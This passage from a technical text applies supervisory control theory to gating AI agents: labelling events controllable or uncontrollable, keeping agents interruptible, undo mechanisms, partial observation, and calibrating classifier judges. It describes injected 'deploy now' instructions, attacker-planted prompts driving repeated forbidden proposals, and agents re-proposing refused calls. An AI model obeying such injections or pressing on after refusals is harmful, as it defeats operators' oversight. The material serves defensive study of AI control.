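Once an action such as a bank transfer has started, whether the gate can still intervene depends on which later events it can block. An engineer has to label these events "controllable" or "uncontrollable", because the deletion algorithm relies on the labels and cannot determine them itself.

A label is truthful if it matches what the gate can do, and optimistic if it marks an event as controllable when the gate cannot block it. Suppose an engineer had labelled the bookkeeping agent's *crash* as controllable. The algorithm would have kept D, and the supervisor would have permitted *detach* and relied on refusing *crash* later. The job could still have crashed and corrupted the records. Labelling an event as uncontrollable when the gate can block it is a safer mistake, because it only makes the supervisor stricter.

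In factory models, it is usually obvious whether an event should be labeled controllable. *Optimal Supervisory Control Synthesis* (2009), for example, has a supervisor that can keep a machine from starting but not from finishing. Events are easier to mislabel in software, because a tool call looks like a single event even when the work behind it takes an hour.

### A release agent and a freeze

Gu and Zhu show how much depends on one label in the model of their software-release agent. The run ends if the patch fails its checks or a human reviewer rejects it. If the reviewer approves it, the agent can start a rollout, which installs the new software. An incident can freeze releases at any moment, and no release may go live until the freeze ends.

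The incident resembles a stop request because the supervisor cannot prevent it and it may arrive in the middle of a rollout. But a freeze stops only releases, so the agent may continue planning and testing.

The model is a Petri net with 20 places and 18 transitions. Its state is a marking, which gives the number of tokens in each place. Starting a rollout uses up the token produced by the reviewer's approval, so each approval allows only one rollout. Starting also requires a token in the place "no freeze" but returns it immediately, so an incident can still move that token to "frozen" during the rollout.

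A marking is forbidden if a release went live during a freeze. The terminal markings are the acceptable ends, where the release went live properly, the patch failed its checks or review, or the gate discarded a rollout that a freeze had caught. Each end can occur with or without a freeze in force, so there are six terminal markings.

### Five versions of the same agent

Gu and Zhu computed the maximally permissive supervisor for five versions of the net. In the first four, a release goes live as soon as the rollout finishes. The simplest version lacks the events *abort*, which discards a rollout caught by a freeze, and *thaw*, which ends the freeze. In the table, a marking is safe if no series of uncontrollable events leads from it to a forbidden marking.

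| Version | All markings | Safe markings | Safe markings that keep a path to an end | Markings reached under the supervisor | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step rollout, optimistic labels | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | no |
| The same with *abort* | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | no |
| The same with *abort* and *thaw* | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| The same with *abort* and *thaw*, truthful label for completion | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | no |
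| Two-step rollout, truthful label for completion | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | yes |

In the simplest version, a freeze never ends. A rollout caught by the freeze can neither finish safely nor be discarded, and the agent can never use an approval it already holds. Both situations are dead ends. Because an incident can follow any approval, the algorithm also deletes the corresponding markings that have no freeze, so the supervisor has to prevent the approval itself. Adding *abort* lets a caught rollout end, but the unused approval is still a dead end. With *thaw*, the agent can use the approval after the freeze, so the supervisor permits deployment.

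This supervisor depends on an optimistic label, which marks *finish* as an event it can block. It therefore lets the agent start a rollout, since it could block *finish* if an incident happened first. But the deployment infrastructure actually finishes a rollout without checking the gate. The run *start, incident, finish* then puts a release live during a freeze, even though the computation had excluded that run.

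Gu and Zhu call the labelling that makes *finish* uncontrollable "honest". Under this labelling, the algorithm deletes the marking where a rollout is under way during a freeze, because *finish* leads from there to a forbidden marking. It then deletes the marking where a rollout is under way without a freeze, because *incident* leads from there to the first. Removing these two and the two forbidden markings leaves 26 of the 30 markings. Every *start* now leads to a deleted marking, so no safe supervisor permits any deployment, even without the nonblocking requirement.

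An approval is now useless, so the algorithm deletes the two markings in which the agent holds one, leaving 24. The agent can reach 20 of these, since the other four come after a rollout. The supervisor blocks *approve*, which is a human decision, to keep the agent out of the dead end. It can do this only because this version still labels test judgments and human reviews as controllable.

If these are uncontrollable too, the deletions continue back to the start of the workflow:

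1. The reviewer may approve the patch, so the algorithm deletes the markings where the patch is under review.
2. A patch that has passed its checks can only go to review, so those markings are now dead ends.
3. The checks may succeed, so the markings where the agent awaits their result must go as well.
4. All earlier markings lead to an end only through that result, so the algorithm deletes them, including the initial one.

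Only the six terminal markings remain, and the agent does not start in any of them, so no safe nonblocking supervisor exists. The designer could make one possible by adding a step that lets the agent give up, but the agent still could not deploy anything. To permit deployment safely, the designer has to change how the rollout works.

The fifth version splits the rollout into two steps. *Finish* is still uncontrollable, but it now stages the new software without making it live. A separate event, *publish*, makes it live, and the gate can block that event. If an incident happens during the rollout, the infrastructure may still finish, but the gate blocks *publish* until the freeze ends. The algorithm deletes only the two forbidden markings, and the agent can deploy. Both results hold even if test judgments and reviews are uncontrollable.

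These results concern a small model rather than a deployed agent. Gu and Zhu also ran a simulation, but they used a script in place of the language model. The script usually proposed the correct next action, but sometimes acted too early or followed an injected instruction to deploy at once. The gate prevented every unauthorised deployment in 10,000 runs at each setting. Without the gate, about 15% of runs included an unauthorised deployment even when there was no injection. The script included no incidents, so the simulation did not test interruption. It also did not test how a real model reacts to refusals.

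### Where the refusable step has to be

The case suggests that an action people may need to interrupt should have either a step after its start that the gate can refuse or a way to undo it. An engineer can check the first option by hand by tracing every possible sequence of uncontrollable events from just after the action starts, counting the interruption as one of those events. If any sequence reaches a forbidden state, the supervisor has to refuse the start. The one-step rollout has such a sequence, *incident, finish*, but the two-step rollout has none.

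The refusable step must also take effect quickly. If *publish* took ten minutes to reach all the servers, nobody could stop the release if an incident occurred during those minutes. Gu and Zhu's safety proof applies to a running system only if, among other conditions, no outside event occurs between an action taking effect and the gate recording it. Splitting the rollout therefore shortens the period in which nobody can stop the release, but does not remove it.

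Forcing is another solution. The one-step rollout already has *abort*, but *finish* may happen first. If the gate could force *abort* to happen before *finish*, Reniers and Cai's algorithm would keep the markings in which a rollout is under way, and the supervisor could permit deployment. The engineer would then need evidence that the infrastructure can carry out *abort* at every moment before the release goes live.

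The two-step rollout has a weakness if the incident represents a stop request. If a freeze occurs while a release is staged or an approval is unused, the process can end only after *thaw*, which corresponds to the operator withdrawing the request. Ware and Malik's progressive events detect this fault. In this net, *abort* applies only to a rollout that has not finished. To make the stop final, the designer would have to extend *abort* to staged releases and let the agent give up an unused approval.

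### What counts as an undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Saving a copy of the state meets only the first condition.

Even a successful restoration can cause new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed it. Restoring the saved copy erased the other writer's work in every trial. A more careful procedure removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs and left the file unchanged when they affected the same line.

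A system has to prepare to undo an action before performing it. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, divides each tool into three parts: one saves what the undo will need, one performs the action and one reverses it. Before a database is deleted, for example, the first part saves its structure and contents.

Undoing an action helps a supervisor only if the designer can tolerate its effect in the meantime. If a release must not be live during a freeze, even for a minute, withdrawing it afterwards is too late.

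### A payment

In the bookkeeping table, the bank's *done* is harmless because it leads back to W. But if the operator presses the stop button because an invoice is forged, *done* completes a theft, and nobody can refuse it. If any invoice might be forged, the rule requires the supervisor to refuse *begin* for all of them.

A two-step payment solves this. The agent first proposes *reserve*, which sets the money aside at the bank, and later *pay*, which transfers it. After a stop request, the gate blocks *pay*. The reservation then expires, the agent returns to W and the gate forces *halt*. The reservation needs a fixed deadline, or the gate must be able to release the money.

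Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe holds with an expiry date as one way to keep provisional actions from becoming final too soon. In their example, an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed but together exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If the agent had placed holds on both instead of booking them, it could have let either hold expire.

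Whether a refund counts as an undo depends on the payment. *CoAgent* treats payments as impossible to reverse. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats refundable purchases as reversible at a cost but holds back bank transfers until the whole workflow has succeeded. A refund that requires the recipient's consent fails Waghmare and Sufi's second condition. It is also an uncontrollable event, like the bank's confirmation of a cancellation.

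### A message

Once an agent has sent an email, the gate can no longer block it. A correction may limit the damage, but the recipient still knows what the first email said. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier has already done.

The two-step version uses an outbox. The agent proposes *queue*, and the gate later executes *send*. If a stop request arrives in between, the gate discards the message. Mohammadi and colleagues' software works this way and notifies the agent that the message is waiting, so the agent can continue.

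The researchers tested it on 500 messages that should not have gone out, for example because an earlier step had failed or timed out. None went out, while a method that tried to repair the damage afterwards let 400 through. In a separate test, both methods delivered all 500 legitimate messages. When the researchers deliberately gave sending the wrong label without changing the mechanism, the software did not hold sending back, and 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out.

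An outbox does not work if the agent needs a reply before it can continue. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating for a user has to make an offer to learn how the other side will react. The gate can block the next offer, but it cannot recall one that has already been sent.

### A subprocess

A subprocess is a program that the agent starts and that then runs by itself, like the unattended job in state D. If it runs on a machine that the gate controls, the gate can kill it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes killing the whole process group, which normally includes any programs the job has started, even though this loses partial work.

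Killing a job that has been rewriting the company's records is not enough, because half-converted records may be as useless as corrupt ones. The job should work on a copy. A separate event, *install*, replaces the original records with the copy after the job finishes, and the gate can refuse it. *Crash* now ruins only the copy and leads back to W instead of B, so the supervisor can permit *detach*. After a stop request, the gate kills the job, refuses *install* and forces *halt*. *Install* must happen all at once, for the same reason as *publish*.

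The gate usually has less control over a job on someone else's server. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, part of a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets the agent's software request cancellation. The server must acknowledge the request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work", so the job's completion should be labeled "uncontrollable". Running the job on a copy still helps if the server does not install the result itself.

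Agent frameworks, the software packages developers use to build agents, have similar limits. *Airlock* (2026) compares several and finds that stopping work already under way mostly depends on the tool's cooperation, and that only killing a process forces a stop. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) documents tool calls that took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. An engineer who labels completion controllable because the interface has a cancel button may therefore be wrong.

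### Finding the true labels

Tool descriptions rarely show whether a tool can undo an action or split it into two steps. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools on servers listed in the protocol's official registry. The standard defines four optional hints, such as whether a tool only reads data or may destroy something. About 26% of the descriptions included none of these hints, and none of the four covers undoing or splitting an action.

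Expert judgment is uncertain too. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for the actions of 536 tools. When one of them reviewed a sample with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the draft in only 75 of 148 cases and were more pessimistic in 67. The draft therefore could not serve as a settled list of labels, although the review was not independent and so does not show which ratings were right.

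An engineer can test whether the action can be stopped by starting it in a test environment, requesting a stop at different moments and checking what happens in the outside system. If the action completes even once after a stop request, that proves the gate cannot reliably prevent it. Repeated successful stops are weaker evidence that the gate is reliable, because the next request may arrive too late.

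## What does maximal permissiveness give, and what does it cost?

If the labels are accurate and the maximally permissive supervisor observes every event, it disables an event only when necessary. Allowing a disabled event would put the agent in a state from which no supervisor could both keep it out of the forbidden states and preserve a path to a marked state.

Suppose the accountants complain that the bookkeeping agent's supervisor refuses *detach*, so their record conversions no longer run. The engineer can trace the refusal to *crash*, which the gate cannot block. Any rule that allowed *detach* would be unsafe in this plant, so there is no point in looking for a more lenient one. Somebody has to change the job itself, for example by running it on a copy. A hand-written ban on unattended jobs would not show that a more lenient rule is unsafe, because its author may just have been cautious.

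The refusals are necessary only to meet the specification, which may itself be too strict. In one test in *LEANGUARD*, agents in seven kinds of application were allowed to read a customer's records but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. A maximally permissive supervisor would not have helped, because the specification ruled out changes that many of the tasks required.

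### Leaving the agent its choices

*On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) applies maximal permissiveness to agents whose behaviour is written as a program with some choices left open. The supervisor removes only the choices it must. The paper compares it to a babysitter who cannot keep a child from getting muddy once the child is outside. If the child has to stay clean, the babysitter must keep the child inside, although going out is harmless in itself.

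In another of their examples, an agent picks up an object, uses it any number of times, repairs it if it breaks and finally discards it. The specification allows each object to break at most once. Breakage is uncontrollable, so letting the agent use a repaired object would risk a second break. The maximally permissive supervisor therefore allows unlimited use until the object breaks, but makes the agent discard it immediately after the first repair.

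De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a unique maximally permissive supervisor always exists, although it may allow nothing. Their proof also covers programs with infinitely many states, such as one with an unlimited supply of objects. Because these states cannot all be listed in advance, their method looks ahead during the run and refuses a controllable action if some series of uncontrollable actions could follow it and violate the specification.

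In *Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2018) describe the aim as enforcing the requirements while leaving the agent as much autonomy as possible. Their delivery agent has to take an express shipment to a café without delay. The supervisor rules out one road because it leads to a place where bad weather or maintenance may delay the shipment, but lets the agent choose between two others. This freedom is useful for a learned policy, which may have picked up something the plant model lacks, such as which road is usually faster.

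### When the agent asks again

In the basic theory, a refusal costs nothing, but a language-model agent that proposes again after a refusal needs another call to the model. Gu and Zhu add this cost to the theory in what they call the replanning closed loop. In each round, one of three things happens:

- The environment moves, at no cost.
- The policy makes a proposal that the gate executes, at a cost c between 0 and 1.
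- The policy makes a proposal that the gate refuses, at a cost of 1, and the state stays the same.

If c = 0, the total cost is the number of refusals, and if c = 1, it is the number of calls to the model. The supervisor's intrusiveness is the expected total cost over a run. As in their termination result, Gu and Zhu assume that the policy's probabilities depend only on the current state. They also assume that the policy has no access to the list of events the gate would permit, because that information might change its proposals.

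In the main example, an agent can go directly to its goal or enter a room. From the room, it can leave for the goal or cause a forbidden fault. At the start, the policy proposes entering the room with probability a and going directly to the goal with probability 1 − a. In the room, it proposes the fault with probability b and leaving with probability 1 − b. The gate can refuse any of these actions.

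The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent into the room, because the gate can refuse the fault there. A stricter supervisor refuses entry. Both keep the agent away from the fault and leave it a path to the goal, but they differ in the expected number of calls:

- Under the permissive supervisor, the gate always executes the first proposal. With probability a, this takes the agent into the room, where it needs 1/(1 − b) calls on average to leave. The total is 1 + a/(1 − b).
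- Under the stricter supervisor, each call has a 1 − a chance of being the direct route, so the total is 1/(1 − a).

For a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, this gives 51 calls under the permissive supervisor and 2 under the stricter one. The permissive supervisor requires more calls whenever b is greater than a. If a stays fixed and b approaches 1, the permissive supervisor's total grows without limit, while the stricter one's stays at 1/(1 − a). b could plausibly be close to 1 if the policy's context contains a persistent instruction, planted by an attacker, to produce the fault.

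Gu and Zhu show that no correct supervisor needs fewer calls per visit to any state than the maximally permissive one. But minimising refusals in each state does not necessarily minimise them over the whole run. The maximally permissive supervisor can need more calls overall because it can let the agent into a state where the agent makes many bad proposals.

If the developer limits each run to N calls, the agent uses up its calls and fails the task with probability a·bᴺ⁻¹ under the permissive supervisor and aᴺ under the stricter one. With a limit of 20 calls and the same values of a and b, these probabilities are 41% and about one in a million.

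*LEANGUARD* reports how often real models repeat blocked calls. Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct forbidden actions, or about 1.9 per action, when told only that the call had not run. When it was also given the violated rule and a hint, the average fell to 1.4. Across five models, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. If a model repeated a refused call with a constant probability, 1.9 calls per action would imply a probability of about 48%, far below the 99% in the example. But these were customer-service tasks without an attacker. The effect of the hint also suggests that a model's next proposal depends on what it has just read, contrary to Gu and Zhu's assumption.

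Each wasted call takes time and money. It also delays any *halt* the policy might propose, which matters if the gate cannot force one.

### A threshold for refusing earlier

Gu and Zhu's Theorem 2 determines which additional refusals are worthwhile. Let J(s) be the lowest expected cost, from state s to the end of the run, that any correct supervisor can achieve. Suppose the maximally permissive supervisor allows an event that leads from s to s′. Executing the event costs c now and J(s′) later, while refusing it costs 1 now and leaves J(s) still to pay. The less intrusive supervisor allows the event exactly when

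c + J(s′) ≤ 1 + J(s).

The value of J in one state depends on its values in others, so an engineer has to compute them all together. Gu and Zhu prove that there is only one solution and that the computation takes time polynomial in the number of states. In the room example with c = 1, the rule lets the agent into the room exactly when b ≤ a.

Several supervisors may share the lowest cost, and the rule selects the most permissive of them. For instance, if the agent can read a file at the start, allowing the read and refusing it both take one call and leave the agent in the same state, so the rule allows it.

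Gu and Zhu apply the rule to their release agent with the two-step rollout. The agent must run the tests and the security scan, in either order, before a human reviews the patch. Suppose that after the tests but before the scan, the policy has probability h of proposing to start the rollout, perhaps because of an injected "deploy now", and otherwise proposes the scan. The gate refuses every request to start the rollout at this stage because there is no approval yet. Before either check, 15% of proposals are unusable and the rest are split evenly between the tests and the scan. After the scan, 85% of proposals are for the tests.

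If the gate requires the scan to come first, the agent never reaches the state in which it makes these premature requests. But the gate then has to refuse the tests until the scan has run:

- **Cost.** The share of proposals that the gate accepts before either check falls from 85% to 42.5%. This adds 1/0.425 − 1/0.85 = 20/17 refusals on average, or about 1.2.
- **Saving.** Half of all runs would otherwise start with the tests. In those runs, the agent would then need 1/(1 − h) proposals to get to the scan, whereas after a scan it needs only 1/0.85 to get to the tests. The average saving is therefore ½(1/(1 − h) − 1/0.85).

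The refusals avoided outnumber those added exactly when h is greater than 43/60, or about 72%. The net reduction is 3.2 refusals per run at h = 0.9 and 23.2 at h = 0.98. If premature requests were equally likely after either check, changing the order would not reduce refusals, and the rule would allow either order. These figures are exact for the policy that Gu and Zhu invented, but they are not measurements of a language model.

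The designer can also assign a cost to the way a run ends, which can undermine interruptibility. In the release model, if discarding a rollout caught by a freeze costs more than about 6.3 refusals, the rule refuses *abort* and leaves the agent waiting for the freeze to end. The supervisor is still safe and nonblocking, but an operator who wants the rollout stopped would not want *abort* refused to reduce cost. A designer who uses the rule should therefore exempt the events that stop the agent.

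### When the estimate of the agent is wrong

Unlike the maximally permissive supervisor, the rule requires an estimate of the policy's probabilities. Suppose a designer estimates a = 0.5 and b = 0.99 and therefore refuses entry to the room. If the true values are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, the agent keeps trying to enter and needs 100 calls on average. Under the permissive supervisor, it would have needed 2.

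The mistake does not compromise safety because the rule can only remove events from those that the maximally permissive supervisor allows, so the gate never executes an event that this supervisor would forbid. The closed loop also stays nonblocking if the estimate gives every permitted action a positive probability. Under that condition, the model of the policy affects only how efficiently the agent works.

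Records of the agent running without a gate are not enough for the estimate. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically when nothing is blocked, so no analysis of ungated records can tell them apart. After a refusal at the first step, however, one ends safely and the other proposes a new violation. A designer could instead start with the maximally permissive supervisor, record what the agent proposes after each refusal, and add refusals only where the agent gets stuck. An attack may still change the probabilities later.

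### Room for error in the plant model

A stricter supervisor may also be safer if the plant model is wrong. The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent enter any state from which the gate can still prevent harm, including states where a single refusal prevents it. In T, for example, the bookkeeping agent is one *halt* away from B. If the specification is only that the company's account must never be overdrawn, the supervisor permits payments until the balance is zero. A €5 bank fee that the engineer left out of the model then overdraws the account.

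*On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues, 2021) proves that more permissive controllers tolerate fewer modelling errors whenever the requirement is to stay within a set of safe states. The paper represents errors as transitions missing from the model, and a controller tolerates an error if it still meets the requirement after those transitions are added. If an action that looks safe in the model can actually lead to harm, a controller that allows it is unsafe, while one that refuses it is unaffected. The controller that allows every action that looks safe in the model therefore tolerates the fewest errors, and the one that refuses every action tolerates them all.

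In the paper's example, a drone observes a building and must avoid a guard drone, which always flies clockwise in the model. The model has 20 states and 5 actions, so there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 conceivable transitions, including the 60 already in the model.

| Controller | Transitions compatible with safety |
|---|---|
| Allows every safe action | 1,716 |
| Lets the drone visit every location | 1,928 |
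| Keeps the drone where the guard never goes | 1,936 |
| Refuses every action | 2,000 |

The controller that keeps the drone in one place is safe however the guard moves. The controller that sends the drone to every location lets it gather more information, but can fail if the guard flies faster than expected.

The subset argument used earlier for policies also applies to supervisors that face uncontrollable events. Suppose that, after every possible history, a stricter supervisor allows only events that the permissive one also allows. Then every run possible under the stricter supervisor is also possible under the permissive one, whatever the real plant is like. Any harm that a modeling error makes possible under the stricter supervisor is therefore also possible under the permissive one, which may allow other harms as well.

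These counts do not measure risk, because most of the conceivable transitions could never happen. Shih and colleagues therefore asked language models to list realistic faults and computed which faults a supervisor tolerates. For their small factory, GPT-5.2 listed 18 possible transitions, 16 of which the researchers judged realistic, and the supervisor tolerated 15 of the 18. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed one realistic fault that GPT-5.2 had missed, so such lists can be incomplete. The researchers also examined a model of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses, some of them fatal. The modeled machine did not stay safe when an operator chose the wrong beam by mistake, which was the kind of error behind the real accidents.

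A designer can respond by writing the margin into the specification. If the balance must stay above €50, the maximally permissive supervisor stops payments earlier, and the forgotten fee does no harm. Meira-Góes and colleagues build the margin into the plant model instead. They add the errors that the controller should tolerate and compute the most permissive controller for the enlarged model. This controller tolerates every added error and is no stricter than that requires.

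*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) shows how to compute controllers that withstand as many unmodeled disturbances as possible, so the designer doesn't have to set the margin in advance. For finite models, this adds only a polynomial amount of computation to ordinary synthesis under mild assumptions, according to *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019).

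The response is convincing because the fault lies in the specification's lack of a margin, not in maximal permissiveness. An explicit margin is also easier to review than whatever caution a hand-written rule happens to include. But the margin covers only errors that the designer listed or that are small enough to fit within it.

A margin can also protect against mistakes by the gate. Suppose the gate wrongly executes one in 10,000 of the proposals it should refuse, independently each time. In the room example with a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, about one run in 200 ends in the fault under the permissive supervisor. If the designer forbids the room as well, the gate has to fail twice before the fault occurs, and the rate drops to about one in a million. The same precaution would restrict the bookkeeping agent much more. Forbidding every state from which a single proposal leads to B would rule out T,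 so the agent could no longer make any payments.

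## What if the supervisor cannot see everything?

Until now, the bookkeeping agent's supervisor has always known whether a transaction is open. Suppose instead that the agent deals with the bank directly, using an access key. The gate can still refuse *begin* by suspending the key, but while the key works, the gate receives no report when a transaction opens or when the bank completes it. The gate can therefore control *begin* but not *done*, and it can observe neither, although the right moment to halt depends on both.

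### Histories that look alike

Let obs(s) be the part of a history s that the supervisor sees. It keeps the visible events in order and erases the rest:

- obs of the empty string is the empty string;
- obs(sσ) is obs(s) followed by σ if the supervisor sees σ, and just obs(s) if it doesn't.

For example, when the history is *begin, done, work, begin*, the supervisor sees only *work*. Control theorists call this map from the full history to what the supervisor sees a natural projection. Ramadge and Wonham also allow different events to look the same, as when a bank sends one message for both completed and failed transfers.

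The supervisor can base its decisions only on obs(s), so it has to treat histories that look alike in the same way. Lin and Wonham studied what this demands of a specification in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). A specification K is observable if the following holds for all strings s and s′ in pre(K) with obs(s) = obs(s′), and for every controllable event e:

- if s followed by e is in pre(K), and s′ followed by e is possible in the plant, then s′ followed by e is also in pre(K).

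In other words, two histories that look alike never require opposite decisions about the same event.

*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) states the existence theorem that a nonblocking supervisor can achieve a nonempty K if and only if K is controllable and observable. Its definition of observability has a second clause about which runs count as complete, but this clause holds automatically whenever pre(K) ∩ M = K.

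The supervisor in the proof allows a controllable event after an observation if the event keeps at least one history with that observation inside pre(K). Because K is observable, the event also keeps any other such history inside pre(K) whenever it can occur after that history. Conversely, any supervisor that achieves K allows the same events after histories with the same observation, so K must be observable.

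### A transaction that nobody reports

The bookkeeping agent's specification is not observable. The supervisor cannot distinguish the empty history from the history *begin*, but *halt* is correct after the empty history, when the agent is in W, and harmful after *begin*, when it is in T. Suppose for the moment that the supervisor doesn't see *work* either. It then sees nothing until the agent halts, so it has to make one decision about each event and keep to it.

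| *begin* | *halt* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| allowed | allowed | The run *begin, halt* ends in B |
| allowed | refused | The agent can make payments but can never halt |
| refused | allowed | The agent can halt but can never make payments |
| refused | refused | The agent can do neither |

Two of these supervisors avoid B and allow something useful, but each allows something the other forbids. A supervisor that combined their permissions would let the agent reach B. If the designer asks only that the agent stay out of B, there are therefore two maximally permissive supervisors, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Requiring that a path to H remain rules out the supervisor that never allows *halt*. Under the other supervisor, the agent stays interruptible but can't carry out its transactions.

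With full observation, merging two solutions was safe because unions preserve controllability, but unions don't preserve observability. Each specification is checked only against its own histories. The specification without payments has no open transactions, so the supervisor can't mistake one for an idle agent. Merging it with the specification that has payments adds histories with open transactions, and the supervisor can then make that mistake.

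If the supervisor does see *work*, requiring H to stay reachable no longer determines a unique supervisor. *Work* is possible only in W, so no transaction is open when it occurs. One supervisor could allow *begin* and refuse *halt* until the first *work*, then refuse *begin* and allow *halt*. Another could switch after the second *work*, or after any later one. All of these supervisors stay out of B and keep a path to H, and no two are comparable.

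A supervisor that blocks *halt* until the hundredth routine step is of little use to an operator who wants to stop the agent today. If the designer requires *halt* to be available whenever the agent is in W, only one answer is again possible. The agent may be in W after any observation, so the supervisor must always allow *halt* and therefore never allow *begin*.

If the bank completes every transaction within five minutes, a supervisor that cannot observe *done* can use a clock instead. It allows *begin* until a stop request arrives, then suspends the key, waits five minutes and allows *halt*. Any open transaction must have finished by then. The agent can still make transactions before the stop request, but the operator may wait up to five minutes even when no transaction was open. The supervisor could avoid that unnecessary wait by reading the bank's list of open transactions, provided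 that the list is current.

### Conditions with a single best solution

Normality is one condition stricter than observability that does have a largest solution, because any union of normal specifications is also normal. A specification is normal if obs(s) alone is enough to tell whether a possible history s belongs to it. But a normal specification never lets the supervisor refuse an unseen event, because the observed history is the same before and after the event.

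Ramadge and Wonham apply normality to two vehicles that must never be in the same section of a one-way track. The track has four sections, and detectors miss one of the crossings between them. The model of all acceptable behaviour has 30 states, and the largest controllable normal solution has 26. In that solution, the second vehicle has to wait at the station until the first reaches the last section, and one of the stoplights is unused.

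Cai and colleagues propose a weaker condition, relative observability. It compares each history in K with all its lookalikes in a larger set of histories. This set stays fixed while the designer considers different versions of K, and a natural choice for it is every history that a fully informed supervisor would allow. Unions preserve relative observability too, and it lets the supervisor disable events it cannot see.

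For the bookkeeping agent, the largest solution is empty under both conditions, even though refusing *begin* works. A fully informed supervisor allows *begin* whenever the agent is in W, so every history after which *halt* is right looks the same to the partially informed supervisor as one with an open transaction. The designer has to rule out transactions first and then run the computation on the remaining behavior.

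Checking whether an existing specification is observable takes little computation. Lecture notes by Schmidt give a test for which the computation required grows with n²m, where n is the number of states in the specification automaton and m is the number in the plant. Finding a good supervisor is much harder, and Ramadge and Wonham describe most control problems with partial information as NP-complete or worse.

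### Forcing a halt without knowing the state

Forcing removed the need for the policy to propose *halt*, but it doesn't tell the gate when *halt* is safe. Tong and Cai worked out in July 2026 what a supervisor can achieve by forcing events when it sees only some of them. They call their condition forcing consistency. For every observation w, there must be one set F of forcible events that works for every history s in pre(K) with obs(s) = w:

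- if some event in F can happen after s, the events that K allows after s are exactly those events in F that can happen;
- if no event in F can happen after s, K allows everything that can happen after s.

Tong and Cai prove that a supervisor can achieve K by forcing alone if and only if K is forcing consistent. To check this condition, an engineer builds an observer, an automaton that tracks the set of states the plant might be in after each observation. The engineer then tries every subset of the forcible events at each observer state. With ten forcible events, each state requires checking 1,024 subsets. Tong and Cai leave faster algorithms to future work, along with supervisors that can refuse events as well as force them.

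After a stop request, the bookkeeping agent may be in W, where only *halt* should happen, or in T, where only *done* should. If F contains *halt*, the first condition fails in T, because *halt* can happen there and K doesn't allow it. If F doesn't contain *halt*, the second condition fails in W, because the agent could keep working. So no suitable F exists, and adding refusals would not help, since *halt* would still be right in one state and wrong in the other. The emergency stop that motivates forced events is therefore unsafe in this plant unless the gate waits until the bank's deadline has passed.

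Changing the *halt* event can solve the problem without giving the supervisor more information. Suppose *halt* begins by closing the session, which the bank allows only when no transaction is open. *Halt* is then impossible in T, so the gate can request it immediately and keep requesting it. While the agent is in T, nothing happens until *done*, and once it is in W, *halt* comes next. Both conditions hold with F = {*halt*}.

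Alternatively, the gate could force an event *settle*, which cancels any open transaction and does nothing if there is none. This command is right in both states. Once the gate observes that *settle* has completed, the agent must be in W, so the gate can force *halt*. As with *rollback*, the bank has to cancel the transaction as part of the event, not just accept a request to cancel it.

There may again be no best supervisor. In Tong and Cai's example, a system takes one of two unseen turns. After the first turn, two harmless events are possible. After the second, one of those harmless events or a harmful one can follow. A supervisor can force the first turn and leave both of its continuations open, or it can leave the turn free and then force the harmless event that the two turns share. Neither allows everything the other does. (Tong and Cai name a different second supervisor, which forces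 the second turn. It isn't maximal, because leaving the turn free allows strictly more, but their conclusion still holds.)

### When a classifier does the looking

Some distinctions don't appear as separate events. For example, the same *begin* event could pay a supplier or a thief. If the gate uses a classifier to assess the content, it gets a score instead of a clear observation and blocks proposals that score above a threshold. Honest and dishonest payments can receive the same score, so lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate work.

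Ray shows exactly how good this trade-off can get, as long as the gate's decisions don't affect what is proposed next. The best gate blocks the proposals whose observed features are most common in violations relative to legitimate actions. For any tolerated rate of missed violations, no other rule or combination of rules using the same information can achieve a lower rate of false blocks.

Better information can help a great deal. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and text. In one case of each pair, the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from the output of a tool, which has no authority to give orders. A judge given only the call has to score both the same. When also given the source, a language model with 3 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised case as riskier 56% of the time, counting ties as half (chance is 50%). A model with 7 billion parameters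 reached 97%.

**Calibration.** A designer who wants a guarantee can set the threshold using known violations, as Ray does with a standard statistical method. With n violations and a tolerated miss rate τ, the designer rounds (n + 1)τ down to a whole number k and uses the k-th lowest score among the violations as the threshold. If future violations statistically resemble these examples, the expected miss rate is at most τ, averaged over the choice of calibration examples. If k is zero, the gate has to block everything.

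This happened in Ray's test of 23 judges on 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, 35 of which were violations. Each calibration used about half of the violations, fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% target, so all 23 judges met the target by blocking every instruction. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. With a 20% target, it missed 14% of violations, but the uncertainty was too large to confirm that it met the target.

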